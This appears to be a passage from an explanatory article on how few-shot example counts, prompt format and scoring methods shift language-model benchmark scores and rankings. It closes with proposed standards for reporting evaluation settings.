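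Example counts still vary in 2025 and 2026. For base models, *2 OLMo 2 Furious* follows Gu and colleagues' standard of five examples per benchmark. The *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025), on small models for phones and laptops, uses five examples on MMLU and five with reasoning on *MMLU-Pro*. It uses none on MMMLU, a translation of MMLU into other languages, but compares the MMLU and MMMLU scores directly. The 1.2-billion-parameter model scored 55.2% on MMLU and averaged 46.7% over seven translations, which the report treats as a sign of good transfer between languages.

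The missing examples may account for part of that 8.5-point gap, and perhaps for more of the gap in some rival models. Qwen3 0.6B scored 44.9% on MMLU and 30.8% on the translations in the same report. Turatali and colleagues found that five examples raised that model's English score by 9.4 points. The LFM2 scoring program always picks a letter, so unreadable replies can't have lowered the scores, but the examples may still help the model choose the right one.

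Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks commercial and open models, gives no examples to any model, including reasoning models. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* explains that this tests whether a model can follow directions and suits modern chat models. The company's main index, now in version 5.0.1, no longer contains any multiple-choice tests. The company separately reports scores on Global-MMLU-Lite, a small multilingual version of MMLU, in 16 languages and without examples. NVIDIA's catalogue has a five-example version in eight languages, so two scores on "Global-MMLU-Lite" may differ in both the number of examples and the languages covered.

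### Stanford's repeat of 25 MMLU scores

In May 2024 Mai and Liang tested 25 models on all 57 MMLU subjects, using the same five examples per subject for every model, and compared the results with the developers' own figures. The differences ranged from −5.0 points for Claude 2.1 to +1.8 for Gemma 7B. All eight models available only through a company's own service scored lower than their developers had reported, by 3.1 points on average. Of the 17 models with downloadable weights, 13 scored higher than the published figure, and all but Mistral 7B, at −3.5, came within 1.8 points of it.

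Mai and Liang list several possible causes. Some developers had tested internal versions that outsiders can't use, as OpenAI did for GPT-4 and Google for PaLM 2, and many had not published their full prompts. Mai and Liang also took the letter the model wrote as its answer, while many developers of open models compare the probabilities the model assigns to each letter. The results don't show how much each contributed.

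The prompts differed even though they included the same five examples. Claude 3's prompt also asked for a single letter, because the model otherwise answered in full sentences, and Claude 2's prompt used a different layout because Anthropic's service rejected any other. Adding the request was sensible, since the test was supposed to measure knowledge.

The differences changed the order of some models. Claude 2.1 led Mixtral 8x22B by 0.9 points in the developers' figures and trailed it by 4.3 in Stanford's. Gemini 1.0 Pro had three five-shot scores: 71.8% from Google, 70.0% from Mai and Liang, and 65.2% from another outside team.

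When Google launched Gemini Ultra, it compared the model's score of 90.04% with GPT-4's 86.4%, but the two scores came from different methods. Gemini Ultra had used "chain-of-thought with uncertainty routing", while GPT-4 had used five ordinary examples. With five ordinary examples, Gemini Ultra scored 83.7%, which is 2.7 points below GPT-4's score rather than 3.6 points above it.

### Mixed counts and reversed rankings

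The same thing can happen by accident when a reader collects scores from different places. Gu and colleagues gathered these ARC-Challenge accuracies from Hugging Face's ranking, which used 25 examples, and Meta's Llama 2 paper, which used none. Both used the cloze format and corrected for length in the same way.

| Model | No examples | 25 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 45.9 | 53.1 |
| Falcon 7B | 42.4 | 47.9 |

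Llama 2 leads Falcon by 3.5 points without examples and by 5.2 with 25. But comparing Falcon's 47.9% from the ranking, measured with 25 examples, to Llama 2's 45.9% from Meta's paper, measured with none, puts Falcon ahead by 2 points. A mixed comparison like this puts the weaker model ahead whenever its gain from examples (5.5 points here) is larger than its deficit without them (3.5).

A difference of five examples can reverse the ranking of two models. In Turatali and colleagues' Kyrgyz test, Qwen3 8B scored higher than Qwen3 4B both without examples (32.1% to 30.3%) and with five (44.5% to 38.5%). But a table that gave the smaller model's five-shot score and the larger model's zero-shot score would show the smaller model ahead by 6.4 points.

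Rankings can also change when every model gets the same number of examples, because some models gain more than others. In Turatali and colleagues' English scores for 14 models, six of the 91 pairs changed order when the number of examples rose from zero to five, and a seventh became a tie. Five of the six changes involved the two smallest Qwen3 models, which gained most. Among the nine models tested on M3KE's Chinese exams, five of 36 pairs changed order. On each test, the top model stayed the same. The order of a base model and its chat version changes more easily, as the reversals on the Chinese finance exams showed.

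### Studies of unstable rankings

Most research on unstable rankings has varied something other than the number of examples. Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues (2024), in *When Benchmarks are Targets*, ranked 11 open models on MMLU in more than 20 ways. Models moved by up to eight places when the researchers replaced the letters A to D with rare symbols, put every correct answer in the same position or switched to the cloze format. When they shuffled the options in three subjects, 12 of the 55 pairs of models changed order, judging by the published accuracies. The three subjects have only about 300 questions in total, so sampling error may explain some of the changes.

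Changing the content of the examples mattered much less. Alzahrani and colleagues tried trivial questions and questions from other subjects, among other changes, and the new model rankings agreed with the original at above 0.9, where 1 means the same order. This is reassuring for MMLU, because its choice of five fixed examples could in principle favor some models. However, all the models still favored certain answer choices when given five examples, as they did with none.

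*There Is No Neutral Harness* (Parupudi, 2026) used no examples in any prompt. It tested twelve instruction-tuned models on 3,679 questions from ARC, HellaSwag, MMLU and TruthfulQA under 26 settings, which differed in option order, prompt layout and scoring method. Google's Gemma 4 31B scored from 31% to 89% across the 26 settings. Four models ranked first under at least one setting, including Mixtral 8x7B, which ranked 11th under the reference setting. However, two of the four ranked first under only one setting each, by one question and by three, so first place varied less than the count of four implies.

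Parupudi found that the scoring method mattered more than the layout or the order of options. However, the format changed along with the scoring method in that design, because the settings with probability scoring hid the options and the others showed them.

The wording of instructions can also change how models rank. *State of What Art? (2024)* found that on 15 of 25 tasks, some paraphrases of the instruction produced rankings that mostly disagreed. Examples should reduce this problem. In *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026), models were substantially less sensitive to the prompt on MMLU with one example than with none, and larger and instruction-tuned models were less sensitive to begin with. One example may therefore make a ranking more stable even where it hardly raises the scores.

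### Choosing a setting for a purpose

Developers tracking a base model during training need a score that rises as soon as the model learns something, and the lettered format doesn't provide one early on. When Gu and colleagues plotted OLMo 7B's MMLU accuracy during training, the lettered score stayed at chance until the model had trained on about 400 billion tokens, while the cloze score was already giving a useful signal. The lettered score later overtook the cloze score, but in some models it never does. Pythia 6.7B scored 24.9% on ARC Easy in the lettered format and 72.6% in the cloze format, both with five examples.

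A fixed set of about five examples, tested in both formats, suits this purpose. It makes sense to plot the two curves separately, because a single curve that switches to the better format will bend when the model learns to answer by letter. *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?* (2024) left out zero-shot tests for base models on the ground that such models shouldn't be able to do tasks without examples. That claim is too strong, since Llama 2 7B scored 45.9% on ARC-Challenge without examples, far above chance. Written-out reasoning is a poor fit here, because Gu and colleagues found that it tended to lower base models' MMLU scores slightly.

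For comparing finished products, a prompt with no examples and a clear request for the answer is closest to ordinary use, since few people type solved questions into a chat assistant. Tuned models also usually gain little from examples. But zero-shot scores depend more on the prompt's wording, so testers should try several wordings and use a program that accepts an answer in any reasonable form. Otherwise, format gain can be mistaken for a difference in quality. In languages where even tuned models gain a lot from examples, it is worth publishing both zero-shot and few-shot scores.

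To find the most a model can do, an evaluator should try several numbers of examples, both formats, and prompts with and without written-out reasoning. These settings should be chosen on questions kept apart from the test, as Brown and colleagues did for GPT-3, because the best of many scores on the test itself will be partly luck. To compare models as well, the evaluator should run the same search for each one. Gemini Ultra's 90.04% may be a fair estimate of what that model could do, but GPT-4's score did not come from a comparable search.

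### Proposed standards

OLMES, a standard by Gu and colleagues, fixes nearly every choice for ten multiple-choice benchmarks. The researchers picked five examples for each benchmark by hand from its training questions, balancing the correct letters. The standard also sets the exact prompt, the length correction for cloze scores and the sample of questions (1,000 when a benchmark has more than 1,500), and it keeps the better of the two formats.

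They chose five partly to save computing time and partly because earlier work suggested that more examples rarely change scores much. To test how much their prompt choices mattered, they replaced three of the five examples, changed the punctuation, or did both, for five models on three benchmarks. The average over all four versions was never more than 1.4 points from the standard score, and they concluded that averaging isn't worth four times the computing. However, that average includes the standard version, which shrinks the difference. Single versions moved by up to 2.8 points, enough to reverse the ranking of two models with close scores.

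*State of What Art?* calls for testing each model with many prompts instead of one fixed prompt, and Parupudi proposes that leaderboards run a grid of settings before they publish rankings. A fixed prompt lets other people reproduce a score, while a set of prompts shows whether a small lead would survive a different choice. A leaderboard could use the fixed prompt for every model and the larger set only for models within a few points of each other.

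Whichever approach a tester takes, a published score is hard to interpret without these details:

- the number of examples, printed beside the score, and whether it was the same for every model;
- where the examples came from and their order, or the full prompt;
- whether the options appeared in the prompt, and whether the program read the model's text or its probabilities;
- what the program did with replies it couldn't read, and how many there were;
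- any instruction or layout that only some of the models received;
- the version of the model and the number of test questions.

One sentence is enough to report a score with its example count and other test settings. For example, one of Gu and colleagues' results could be reported as "Llama 2 7B (base model) scored 54.2% on all 1,172 ARC-Challenge test questions, using five fixed OLMES examples in cloze format, with each option's probability divided by its probability without the question."
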